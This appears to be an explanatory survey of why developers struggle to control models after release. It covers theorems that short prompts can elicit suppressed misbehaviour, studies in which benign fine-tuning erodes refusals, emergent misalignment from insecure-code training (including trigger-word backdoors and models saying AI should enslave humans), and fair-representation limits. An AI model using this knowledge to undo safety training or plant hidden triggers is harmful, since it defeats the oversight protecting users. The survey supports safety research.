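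The prompt may also need to be enormous. In the 2024 construction, the prefix length that guarantees an error of at most ε grows in proportion to ε raised to the power −(10 + 14m + 4m²), where m is the dimension of the sphere the inputs lie on. The smallest m the theorem covers is 8, which gives an exponent of −378, so halving the error multiplies the guaranteed length by 2³⁷⁸, a number with 114 digits. When a transformer's weights are trained instead, the usual estimate is that halving the error multiplies the number of weights by 2⁸, or 256. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that a better construction might need a much shorter prefix. For one-layer transformers, though, *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* proves that the number of soft tokens needed to memorise any dataset can grow exponentially.

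Neither of Petrov and colleagues' papers shows that a developer's model is safe from prompts. The 2023 results suggest that a prompt will rarely teach a model an entirely new skill, but a prefix of one vector was enough to select a skill learned in pretraining, which could include a forbidden one. Petrov and colleagues conclude that if prompts can't create harmful skills but still get harmful answers, safety training must be hiding those skills rather than removing them.

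### Behaviour that is rare but not impossible

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this suspicion into a theorem. They describe a model's output as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here α is the weight of the badly behaved source before anyone has typed anything. Safety training makes α small. A prompt changes the weights of the two sources, much as evidence changes the odds of two hypotheses. The theorem states that if α is above zero and the two sources differ enough, some prompt makes the model behave almost as badly as P₋. A prompt of the following length, counted in sentences, is enough:

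(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

β measures how much the sources differ per sentence, and ε is how far the model's average behaviour score may remain above the limit that P₋ never exceeds.

The prompt length depends on the logarithm of α, so making the behaviour much rarer adds little protection. With β = 5, which is within the range Wolf and colleagues estimated for the LLaMA family of models, and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a length of four sentences if α is one in a million. If the developer makes the behaviour another million times rarer, the length rises to only seven sentences. A developer that relies on rarity alone can't promise that its refusals will withstand prompts longer than this.

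Wolf and colleagues extend the theorem to some common defences, which lengthen the text needed to make the model misbehave but do not rule out misuse. A preset prompt with instructions to behave well increases the required length roughly in proportion to its own. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies have a similar effect. If the developer generates n answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the required length grows by (log n)/β.

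Assuming that the model is a mixture is harmless, since any distribution over texts can be split in two. The result depends mostly on the assumptions about P₋. P₋ must stay distinguishable from P₊ however long the text becomes, and it must behave badly on average after every possible prompt. A model that tended to return to good behaviour after a bad passage might have no such component. A model can also give every harmful sentence a tiny but nonzero probability, as language models generally do, without containing a persistent source of harmful text.

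Nobody can extract the two sources from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used separately trained models as stand-ins in their experiments. The behaviour of Llama 2 13B chat, a model with safety training, deteriorated over a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicts. The researchers measured traits such as agreeableness, which is quite different from giving correct instructions for a weapon. They also found that β was about five times larger for the safety-trained model than for the version without that training. They conjecture from this that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring back.

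The theorem measures behavior one sentence at a time. A single hostile sentence counts as misbehavior, but a user who wants a working laboratory protocol needs many correct sentences in a row. If the model never learned the protocol, its badly behaved source may answer and still get it wrong. The theorem is therefore a stronger argument against relying on trained refusals than against removing dangerous knowledge.

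Petrov and colleagues (2024) cite Wolf and colleagues and suggest that universal approximation raises the same doubt about whether anyone can prevent undesirable behaviour, but they say it is unclear whether the risk carries over to real models. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) proves that if a system's outputs always stay within a permitted set, no prompt can eliminate the error for a user who wants something outside that set. The proof assumes that the restriction holds for every prompt, and Wolf and colleagues doubt that training alone can achieve this.

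Something outside the frozen model might enforce a restriction on its use. Wolf and colleagues suggest limiting prompt length, at least in theory. They also recommend intervening in the model's activations while it runs, an approach their theorem doesn't cover. A host can do both, but the developer of an open-weight model can't enforce either.

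## How fine-tuning changes the model's weights

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so its effects last after a conversation ends, unlike those of a prompt. It can also change how the model responds to inputs unrelated to the task the downstream party had in mind.

### One gradient update

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes its triage tool on a note about chest pain whose correct verdict is "urgent". One training step goes as follows:

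1. The model reads the note and gives "urgent" a probability of 20%.
2. The training program computes the loss, which measures the error. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the correct answer's probability, here −ln 0.2 = 1.61.
3. It computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly.
4. It moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

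If the note's representation is (1, 2) and the last layer's weighted sum is −1.39, the model converts that sum into a 20% probability of "urgent". The gradient is (0.2 − 1) × (1, 2) = (−0.8, −1.6). With a step size of 0.1, the layer's two weights rise by 0.08 and 0.16, which raises the sum by 0.4 and the probability to 27%.

The change in the weights, (0.08, 0.16), is a multiple of (1, 2), the vector that entered the layer. A note whose representation is at right angles to that vector, such as (2, −1), gets the same sum as before, because 2 × 0.08 − 1 × 0.16 = 0. Deeper in the network, plain gradient descent works the same way. Each token adds a rank-one change to a weight matrix, which doesn't alter the matrix's output for vectors at right angles to the token's own.

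### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning of GPT-3 produces 175 billion new weights for every task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, guessed that the useful part of the change to each matrix has a low rank, and trained only changes of that kind:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The original matrix, W, stays frozen. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. The product BA has the same shape as W but a rank of at most r. The constant α scales the change. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model begins exactly as the developer left it.

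Full fine-tuning of a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix W trains all 16,777,216 of its numbers. At rank 8, LoRA trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, about 0.4% as many. On GPT-3, with rank 4 and changes to only two kinds of attention matrix, Hu and colleagues shrank the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The downstream party can also add the change to W permanently, and the merged model then runs as fast as the original.

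LoRA scored about as well as full fine-tuning on the benchmarks that Hu and colleagues used. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab warns in its *lora primer* that LoRA does worse when applied only to attention weights, as Hu and colleagues applied it. When configured well, LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation, according to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*.

Two models with the same score can have quite different weights. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) compared the directions along which each weight matrix stretches its inputs most. The matrices trained with LoRA had strong directions that resembled none in the original, which the paper calls intruder dimensions. Fully fine-tuned matrices had no intruder dimensions, and neither did a model trained with LoRA at rank 2,048. A developer that tests whether a property survives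 full fine-tuning therefore can't assume the same result for small LoRA adapters.

### Why fine-tuning distorts features

Since an update leaves some directions untouched, it might seem harmless to inputs unlike the training data. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explained why it isn't, using a model with two linear layers. One layer turns the input into features and the other is the linear head. In the smallest version, the input has two entries and there is one feature, so the output is

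v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

where b₁ and b₂ are the feature layer's weights and v is the head.

Suppose that after pretraining b₁ = b₂ = 1, and the correct answer to the hospital's task is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The features are perfect, because a head of v = 2 gives the correct answer for every patient. But the hospital trains only on adults, and x₂ records something that appears only in children's notes, so x₂ is zero in all the training data.

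If the hospital trains only a linear head, v has to reach 2 to fit the adults, and the tool is then right for children too.

If the hospital fine-tunes both layers, starting from v = 0, training changes v and b₁ together until their product is 2. It never changes b₂, because x₂ is always zero in the training data. With very small steps, b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1, so training ends at about b₁ = 1.6 and v = 1.25. The tool then computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂. It is still correct for adults, but a child with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 scores 1.25 instead of 2.

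Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. The head adapts to the altered features of familiar inputs and no longer fits the unchanged features of unfamiliar ones. For larger models of this kind, they prove a lower bound on the error for unfamiliar inputs throughout training, so stopping early doesn't remove the problem. The theorem is informative only if the pretrained features are good, the head starts far from the right one, and the unfamiliar inputs contain directions that the training data lack. When the pretrained features are flawed, full fine-tuning can correct them, so it does better on familiar inputs.

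The pattern also appeared in deep networks that classify images. Across ten tests with images unlike the training data, full fine-tuning averaged 59.3% accuracy, while a linear head averaged 66.2%. The gap was widest for models trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings, where full fine-tuning got 55.5% and the linear head got 79.7%. On images like the training data, full fine-tuning did better, with 85.1% accuracy to the linear head's 82.9%.

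The linear account doesn't fully explain real networks. On one dataset, the features of unfamiliar images moved 89% as far as those of familiar ones, though under the theory they should barely move. But when Kumar and colleagues tried the remedy it suggests, training the head first and then fine-tuning everything, the averages rose to 85.7% on familiar images and 68.9% on unfamiliar ones. In the example, a head that already equals 2 leaves no error to correct, so b₁ stays at 1.

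A developer may have measured a property of the base model, such as its robust accuracy, on both children's and adults' notes. After the hospital fine-tunes the model on adults' notes, that measurement may no longer hold for children, and the hospital's own test data won't show whether it does.

### Does fine-tuning remove old skills or cover them?

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on artificial tasks so that they would know which skills each model had. One model learned mainly to count how often the letter *a* occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count *b* instead, on strings that always contained one more *b* than *a*, so the model could succeed by counting *a* and adding one.

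The evidence suggests that the model's ability to count a's survived fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model failed at counting a's, but when the researchers deleted between 5 and 15 neurons, it could count them again and got worse at counting b's. They could also read the number of a's from the model's internal vectors with a linear probe, a linear head trained to detect one fact. They call the part that fine-tuning added a wrapper, meaning a small, local change on top of a skill that is still there.

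Jain and colleagues also tried this with models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned models to stop using plot twists, then trained them to use twists again. Before this retraining, one of these models used twists in 12% of its stories, as did a control model whose pretraining data contained no twists. After 30 training steps, the rates were 56% for the first model and 31% for the control, and after 300 steps they were 69% and 44%. The control had caught up by 3,000 steps. The first model was apparently recovering a skill that the control had to learn.

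Fine-tuning can erase old information instead of covering it. Higher learning rates, which mean larger steps, erased more of it in some of the experiments. Jain and colleagues studied only fine-tuning with learning rates 10 to 1,000 times lower than in pretraining, but most fine-tuning is of that kind, including much of developers' own safety training. If a refusal is a wrapper, the knowledge it blocks is still in the weights, as Petrov and colleagues suspected from their work on prompts.

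### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate written answers. Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own answers, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The two methods seem to change very different amounts of the network.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) examined ten models and seven training algorithms, and found that reinforcement learning changed as few as 5% of the weights. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training only the weights that had changed produces nearly the same model as training all of them. Supervised fine-tuning changes far more of the weights. In two models that *Sparsity Curse* (2026) examined after supervised training in mathematics, 88% and 78% of the weights had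 changed.

At least part of this difference comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can't record a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. If a weight of 1 rises by 0.003, the stored value is still 1. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) finds that the gradients in reinforcement learning are dense, but the steps are so small that rounding hides most of them. It cites evidence that the sparsity vanishes when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) accepts that rounding exaggerates the effect but argues that reinforcement learning also tends to avoid the weights that contribute most to a matrix's strongest directions.

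The number of changed weights doesn't reliably show what the model has lost. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that forgetting is better predicted by the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original on the new task, a measure of how far one model's output distribution is from the other's. Models with a larger divergence forgot more. When reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the old skills.

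Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to the source of the training answers. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that the model already gives some of the time, so it tends to produce a model close to the original. Supervised fine-tuning can use answers from any source. If the lender trains its loan screener on reports in an unusual house style, the model has to change more than the approval decision requires, and probably forgets more as a result.

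### Refusals lost through harmless training

A model can also lose its refusals when it is fine-tuned. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested two models with safety training, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They fine-tuned both on Alpaca and Dolly, two common collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They also fine-tuned Llama-2 on LLaVA-Instruct, which is used to teach models to discuss images. They trained each model for one pass through the data and used the officially recommended settings for Llama-2.

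Before and after fine-tuning, the models received 330 harmful instructions covering 11 categories taken from the two companies' usage policies. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The table shows the share of responses rated 5.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
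| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Most responses still didn't get the worst rating, so fine-tuning weakened the model's safeguards without removing them entirely. The effect varied by category, and fraud, malware, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker ones.

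Qi and colleagues offer two possible causes. The model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or the new data, in which every request gets a helpful answer, may teach it to comply. Their experiments don't distinguish between them. Either way, the hospital probably wouldn't notice, because it would test its tool on triage notes, not on requests for malware.

### Broad misbehaviour from insecure code

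A model that has lost its refusals does harm when someone asks it to, but *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes models that do harm without being asked. The researchers first reported the effect in February 2025 and later published this larger study in *Nature*.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The researchers also asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In 20% of its answers, it said something malicious, such as that AI should enslave humans, or gave harmful or illegal advice. The original GPT-4o never did either. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about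 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

They ran three controls, and none produced similar behaviour:

- They trained models in nearly the same way on secure code.
- They trained models to comply with harmful requests. These complied, but weren't malicious elsewhere. The models trained on insecure code usually did the reverse, and still refused explicit harmful requests.
- They kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for it for a legitimate reason. In *Emergent Misalignment*, their original paper, the reason was a computer security class.

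The last control is the most informative, because the code was the same and only the reason for writing it differed. Betley and colleagues infer that the model generalises from the intention that the answers seem to express, since someone who secretly puts flaws in a stranger's code is probably malicious in other ways too.

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a base model with no safety training, also became misaligned, so a developer can't attribute the misalignment to a fault in its own safety training. The researchers could also produce models that misbehave only when the prompt contains a particular word, and ordinary testing would miss this misbehavior.

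The exact rates mean little outside the experiment. The team selected the eight questions, used GPT-4o as the judge, and found that the rate rose when they asked for answers as code. It is also unclear how often the effect occurs with real data, because most of the training sets have been at least partly machine-written. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on incorrect answers written by people led to broad misalignment only if the resulting model was also slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

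Reading the training data doesn't rule the problem out, however. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers, and researchers removed every sequence with a sinister association, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

### Where the change happens inside the model

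Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause in GPT-4o's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. They compared 2.1 million features before and after training on bad advice, and picked the 1,000 that had grown most. Then they added each of these to the model's activations, or subtracted it, to see the effect.

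The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so Wang and colleagues named it the toxic persona. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm.

They suggest that this happens because a model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. Bad car-repair advice is more likely to come from a villain than from a helpful assistant, so training on it would strengthen the model's tendency to imitate villains, including their views on unrelated subjects such as world domination.

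Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. They raised the rate of misaligned answers in normal models to as much as 62% by strengthening a single feature, and they could also bring misaligned models nearly back to normal. They searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and retrieved stories about villains and domination. The location in the network also seems fairly consistent. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads by how much they contributed to the misaligned direction, and three of the top five were the same in every fine-tuned model.

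Fine-tuning can misalign a model with a very small change to its weights. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which a single rank-one LoRA adapter, the smallest kind, was enough. A downstream party therefore can't assume that a small adapter is harmless.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the misalignment but found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data, and suggests that it may partly reflect such artefacts rather than a stable change in the model. In November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still described the cause as contested. The steering experiments are good evidence that these features can produce the behaviour, but weaker evidence that they explain why a particular training set produces it.

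### Do models return to their pretrained behaviour?

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) claims that safety training is fragile because models are elastic, so further fine-tuning of almost any kind tends to pull them back towards their pretrained behaviour.

Ji and colleagues' theorem treats a model as a compressor of data, which is reasonable because a model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits. The theorem involves three datasets: a large one, such as the pretraining text, a much smaller one for safety training, and a still smaller third one. As the third dataset grows, the model fits the other two less well, at rates inversely proportional to their sizes. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the safety data, the fit to the safety data worsens roughly 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end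 to end, where the softer one does nearly all the stretching.

The theorem assumes that the model has compressed all three datasets together, but developers train on them one after another, and the last one usually has an outsized influence. So the theorem can't show by itself that real models are elastic.

In one direct test of the claim, Ji and colleagues saved copies of a model at three stages of fine-tuning, then trained later copies on the outputs of earlier ones and vice versa. The later copies reached a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by very little (0.1719 against 0.1721). This is weak evidence for elasticity, because earlier copies may simply write more predictable text.

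In another experiment, they trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, but their safety fell faster and they ended up less safe. The same thing happened when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. These results are harder to explain without elasticity.

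Other findings also fit the claim. Jain and colleagues saw old skills return quickly, and Qi and colleagues saw refusals weaken after training unrelated to safety. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on the theory by examining which training examples do the most to pull a model back.

Emergent misalignment is hard to explain as a return to pretrained behaviour. The base model in Betley and colleagues' experiment already had its pretrained behaviour, so it couldn't have become misaligned by returning to it. Wang and colleagues likewise found that in supervised training, a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. Training on insecure code seems to strengthen one of the many characters a model learned in pretraining rather than restore the pretrained mixture.

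A misaligned model also returns to good behaviour easily. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one on secure code, and about 120 examples reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. Correct health advice worked nearly as well. The model was moving back to its state before the insecure code, not to its state before safety training. This is consistent with the theorem, since its large dataset may also be the main body of safety training, but it contradicts the slogan that models return to pretraining. *An Emergent Mirage* adds a reason for caution. Its models also seemed to recover almost at once, but after the researchers corrected for a minor property of the training data, further training could push the models back and forth between misalignment and alignment.

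Data volume can't be the only factor either. Shenfeld and colleagues found that two methods that teach the same task equally well can cause different amounts of forgetting, and in Kumar and colleagues' example the damage depends on which inputs the new data leave out. The evidence better supports the more modest claim that a short period of training is easy to undo, whichever direction it changed the model in.

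Elasticity would matter most if it increased with scale. Ji and colleagues found that it increased with model size across models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, and with pretraining data in one small model as the data grew from 2 to 3 trillion tokens. The leading models now have more than a trillion weights, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, so the trend would have to hold for models more than a hundred times larger than the largest one tested.

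## Fair representations and the tasks they can cover

A developer has the best chance of enforcing fairness downstream when others can only train heads on a frozen representation, because fine-tuning can restore information the developer removed. The developer can then try to remove information about group membership from the representation, so that no head can treat the groups differently. Whether this works depends on the definition of fairness, who the later applicants are, and how much the developer knows about the task.

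### One cleaned representation for every classifier

*Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) proposed splitting the work between two parties. An impartial party, perhaps a regulator, turns each person's record into a representation that doesn't reveal the person's group. Vendors, such as lenders, see only the representation and build whatever classifiers they want. Zemel and colleagues hoped that the representation could be used "in a black-box fashion" to make any classification algorithm fair. The regulator would then not have to rely on a lender's good intentions or know anything about lending.

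Their method assigns each person at random to one of a small number of prototypes, which are typical records that the method learns. A person is more likely to go to a prototype that resembles their own record. Training balances three aims:

- Each prototype should receive the same share of both groups.
- The prototypes should preserve as much of the original records as possible.
- The prototypes should predict a known label well.

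Suppose there are three prototypes, which receive 50%, 30% and 20% of older applicants and 40%, 30% and 30% of younger ones. A lender that sees only each applicant's prototype can accept everyone assigned to the first, so it accepts 50% of older applicants and 40% of younger ones, a gap of 10 percentage points. No other choice of prototypes gives a larger gap. If training makes the shares equal for both groups, every rule based only on the prototypes satisfies demographic parity, whatever the lender is trying to predict.

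### Training against an adversary

A handful of prototypes loses most of the detail in a record. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, used neural networks to compute a richer representation, and added a network called the adversary to look for traces of the group. Training repeats these steps:

1. An encoder turns each record into a representation.
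2. The adversary guesses each person's group from the representation. A decoder tries to reconstruct the record from the representation and the group, and a classifier can also predict a known label.
3. The training program holds the adversary fixed. It adjusts the other networks to reduce their own errors and to make the adversary's guesses worse.
4. It then holds the other networks fixed and adjusts the adversary to guess better.

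The developer keeps only the encoder after training. The decoder makes the encoder retain information that unseen tasks may need. Without the decoder, the encoder would discard everything the known label doesn't require. The decoder receives group membership separately, so the encoder doesn't have to preserve it.

This version is for demographic parity. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true outcome, so the encoder has to hide group membership among people with the same outcome.

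Madras and colleagues tested whether the fairness carries over to new tasks. They used insurance claims and physician records for more than 60,000 patients, split into two groups at age 70. They trained the encoder to preserve the records while hiding age among patients with the same outcome on an index of mortality risk. Then they froze the encoder and trained classifiers with no fairness constraint on ten new tasks, each of which was to predict whether a patient had claimed for a certain type of condition that year.

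Madras and colleagues measured unfairness as the difference in false positive rates plus the difference in false negative rates, on a scale from 0 to 2. Their method was the fairest of five on seven of the ten tasks, with only slightly lower accuracy. On one task, unfairness was 0.181 for a classifier trained directly on the records and 0.051 with their method. On another, it fell only from 0.510 to 0.439, which is still large. They put the average reduction at about 20%, though the reduction calculated from the ten figures they list is closer to 40%.

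The comparison models also show that the adversary's input matters. When the researchers constrained only the classifier's decisions on the original task, and not the representation, predictions on the new tasks were about as unfair as with no constraint.

### The largest possible gap

An exact limit on unfairness follows from comparing the representations of the two groups. Let P₀ and P₁ be the distributions of the representation among younger and older applicants. A yes-or-no classifier accepts some set G of representations, so its parity gap is |P₀(G) − P₁(G)|. The total variation distance between the distributions is the largest such difference over all sets:

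TV(P₀, P₁) = max over G of |P₀(G) − P₁(G)|

No classifier's parity gap can exceed this distance, whoever trains the classifier and for whatever task, because every classifier corresponds to one of the sets. In the example with three prototypes, the distance is 10 points.

The distance also determines how well anyone can guess the group:

1. An adversary guesses "younger" whenever the representation is in G, and "older" otherwise.
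2. It is right about a share P₀(G) of younger applicants and a share 1 − P₁(G) of older ones.
3. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two shares, is ½ + ½(P₀(G) − P₁(G)).
4. With the best choice of G, this equals ½ + ½TV.

Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli state the same equivalence in *Fair Representation* (2021). If the best possible adversary has a balanced accuracy of 60%, the distance is 0.2 and a classifier's gap can reach 20 points. A hostile lender can produce this gap by accepting exactly the applicants whom that adversary labels "younger". If the adversary labels 60% of each group correctly, the lender accepts 60% of younger applicants and 40% of older ones.

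In practice the developer has only an adversary it trained, not the best possible one. If that adversary reaches 52%, the developer knows that a gap of 4 points is possible, but a larger network or a longer training run might reach 60%. A trained adversary therefore gives a lower bound on the worst gap, but the developer needs an upper bound. The adversary's failure is especially weak evidence if the developer also used it to train the encoder, because that training adjusted the encoder to defeat it.

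Madras and colleagues prove their guarantee for an optimal adversary and warn that a weak one leads the data's owner to underestimate the unfairness. They trained a new network to predict age group from their finished representation, and it was right 76.1% of the time. Always guessing the more common group would have been right about 74% of the time, so a little information about age remained. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing information from representations, cites earlier experiments in which new adversaries often recovered what adversarial training seemed to have removed.

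Even a distance of zero guarantees only demographic parity. Suppose half of each group would repay, and the representation is a single bit, z. Among older applicants, z is 1 for those who would repay and 0 for those who would default. Among younger applicants, the values are reversed. Half of each group has z = 1, so z is independent of age. A lender that accepts everyone with z = 1 accepts all the older repayers, none of the younger repayers, and all the younger defaulters. Its decisions satisfy demographic parity but violate equalized odds as badly as possible.

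### Exact erasure against linear heads

If downstream parties can train only linear heads, the developer doesn't need an adversary. *LEACE* gives a formula for removing enough information about the group that no linear predictor of it has a lower average loss than a constant guess. This holds for every convex loss, including the usual logarithmic one.

This condition turns out to be the same as requiring that both groups have the same mean representation. One half of the proof is short:

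1. A linear predictor's average output over a group equals its output at the group's mean representation.
2. With a convex loss, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average output.
3. If the groups have the same mean, the average output is also the same for both. A constant guess of that output then does at least as well as the predictor.

To make the group means equal, the method rescales the representation so that it varies equally in all directions, removes the direction in which the means differ, and reverses the rescaling. With two groups, it removes only one direction out of the 768 in a typical model. No other linear edit that makes the means equal changes the representation less, measured by the average squared change.

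*LEACE* describes the result as statistical parity, which is usually another name for demographic parity. Here it means only that any linear score has the same average in both groups. Equal averages don't ensure equal acceptance rates when a lender applies a cut-off to the score.

Suppose older applicants are represented as (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and younger applicants as (1, −1) or (−1, 1), with each pair equally common within its group. Both groups have a mean of (0, 0), so the method removes nothing. But if a lender adds the two numbers and accepts applicants whose total is above 1, it accepts half of the older applicants and none of the younger ones.

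*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) uses a similar arrangement of four clusters to show another leak. A linear head with four possible answers, perhaps one for each of four loan products, can give a different answer for each cluster, which reveals the group exactly. The paper also proves that a head with only two answers can't leak the group under a condition stricter than equal means, which the four points above don't meet.

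The effect on real linear heads is correspondingly modest. *LEACE* reports an experiment that erased gender from a language model's representations of short biographies and then predicted each person's profession with a linear head. The gap in true positive rates between men and women, averaged over professions, fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when the researchers retrained the head on the erased representations, the gap rose to 0.158. The gap after retraining is the relevant one for a developer, since downstream parties train their own heads.

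Nonlinear heads can recover far more of the erased attribute than linear ones. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the formula to representations of face photographs from four vision models. It measured how often an attacker gives a higher score to a random person with the erased attribute than to a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On new photographs, linear attackers reached about 0.54 to 0.55, and small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. A downstream party that adds a single hidden layer to its head may therefore unintentionally undo most of the protection.

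### When the applicants change

All these guarantees also assume that later applicants resemble the people in the developer's data. Lechner and colleagues show what happens without this assumption. Their result that only a constant representation can guarantee demographic parity for every population has a very short proof:

1. Take any classifier that doesn't give everyone the same answer.
2. There must be someone in one group whom it accepts and someone in the other group whom it rejects. If it accepts nobody in one group, for instance, it must accept someone in the other.
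3. Imagine a population made up half of people like the one it accepts and half of people like the one it rejects. The classifier now accepts all of one group and none of the other, a gap of 100 points.

Any representation that isn't constant permits such a classifier, so it can't carry a guarantee for all populations.

The population in step 3 won't occur in practice, but milder changes can also break parity. Suppose the representation is a single bit, z, and half of each group has z = 1 in the developer's data. The total variation distance between the groups is zero, so every rule based on z satisfies parity. At one branch of the bank, however, 80% of older applicants and 30% of younger ones have z = 1. The rule "accept if z = 1" has a gap of 50 percentage points there, even though the representation and the rule are unchanged.

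Lechner and colleagues argue that this is the normal situation, because applicants differ between lenders, branches, loan sizes and dates. Their illustration is weaker than their theorem. It compares a training set of 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other with a branch that has 80 and 37 applicants. Different group sizes alone don't break parity, because parity compares rates within each group. The problem arises when the older people who apply at a branch differ from older people in general, perhaps because the branch advertises mainly to homeowners.

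The theorem still allows a guarantee over populations close to the developer's own. The total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the worst gap at the branch is at most the original distance plus how far each group's distribution has moved. In the example, the original distance is 0, older applicants have moved by 30 points and younger ones by 20, which gives exactly the 50 points observed. A developer could promise parity up to a stated amount of movement, but the lender would need to know its applicants' groups to measure that movement.

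Lechner and colleagues prove a similar result for equalized odds. They score unfairness from 0 to 1 by averaging the differences between groups in false positive and false negative rates. For any classifier that gives more than one answer and is neither always right nor always wrong, there is a population on which its unfairness is at least 0.5.

### When the task changes

Suppose instead that the population stays the same and only the task changes. Demographic parity can then hold for every task, because it ignores the true outcome. Equalized odds depends on the outcome, and the main theorem of Lechner and colleagues shows that it can't hold in the same way. It concerns two tasks on the same population, where the groups have different success rates in at least one of them. No representation can then meet all of these conditions:

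- Every classifier built on it satisfies equalized odds for one task.
- Every classifier built on it satisfies equalized odds for the other task.
- It allows perfect accuracy on both tasks.

The theorem also requires the two labels to differ without being exact opposites. A perfect classifier for "will default" is wrong about everyone when used for "will repay", so its error rates are 100% in both groups, which satisfies equalized odds.

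A lender might have four older and four younger customers. Three of the older customers and one of the younger ones would repay a loan, and two in each group would buy insurance. If the representation allows perfect accuracy on insurance, somebody can build a classifier that accepts exactly the four people who would buy it. If the lender uses this classifier to decide on loans, it will accept one or two of the three older repayers (33% or 67%). There is only one younger repayer, so the acceptance rate for younger repayers is 0% or 100%. The rates can't match, whichever people would buy insurance, so the classifier violates equalized odds for loans.

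With more people the rates could match, so the general argument has to look at both tasks. Let p be the share of a group that would repay, and let t and u be the insurance classifier's acceptance rates among repayers and defaulters. It accepts a share pt + (1 − p)u of the group. Equalized odds on the loan task requires t and u to be the same in both groups, so the overall acceptance rates differ by

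(p₀ − p₁)(t − u)

where p₀ and p₁ are the shares that would repay in the two groups. In the example, half of each group would buy insurance, so this difference must be zero. Since p₀ and p₁ are unequal, t must equal u, which means that within each group repayers are no more likely to buy insurance than defaulters.

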